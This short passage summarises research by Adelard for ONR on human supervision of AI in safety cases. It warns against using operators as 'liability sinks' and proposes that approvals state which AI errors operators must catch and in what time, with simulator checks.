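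In research for ONR, Adelard warns that organisations often put a person in the loop as a "liability sink", to take the blame for AI errors. To prevent this, the approval should state which errors the supervising operator is expected to catch and how much time they will have. If crews on the simulator can't catch those errors in that time, the operator shouldn't count as a safeguard in the safety case.
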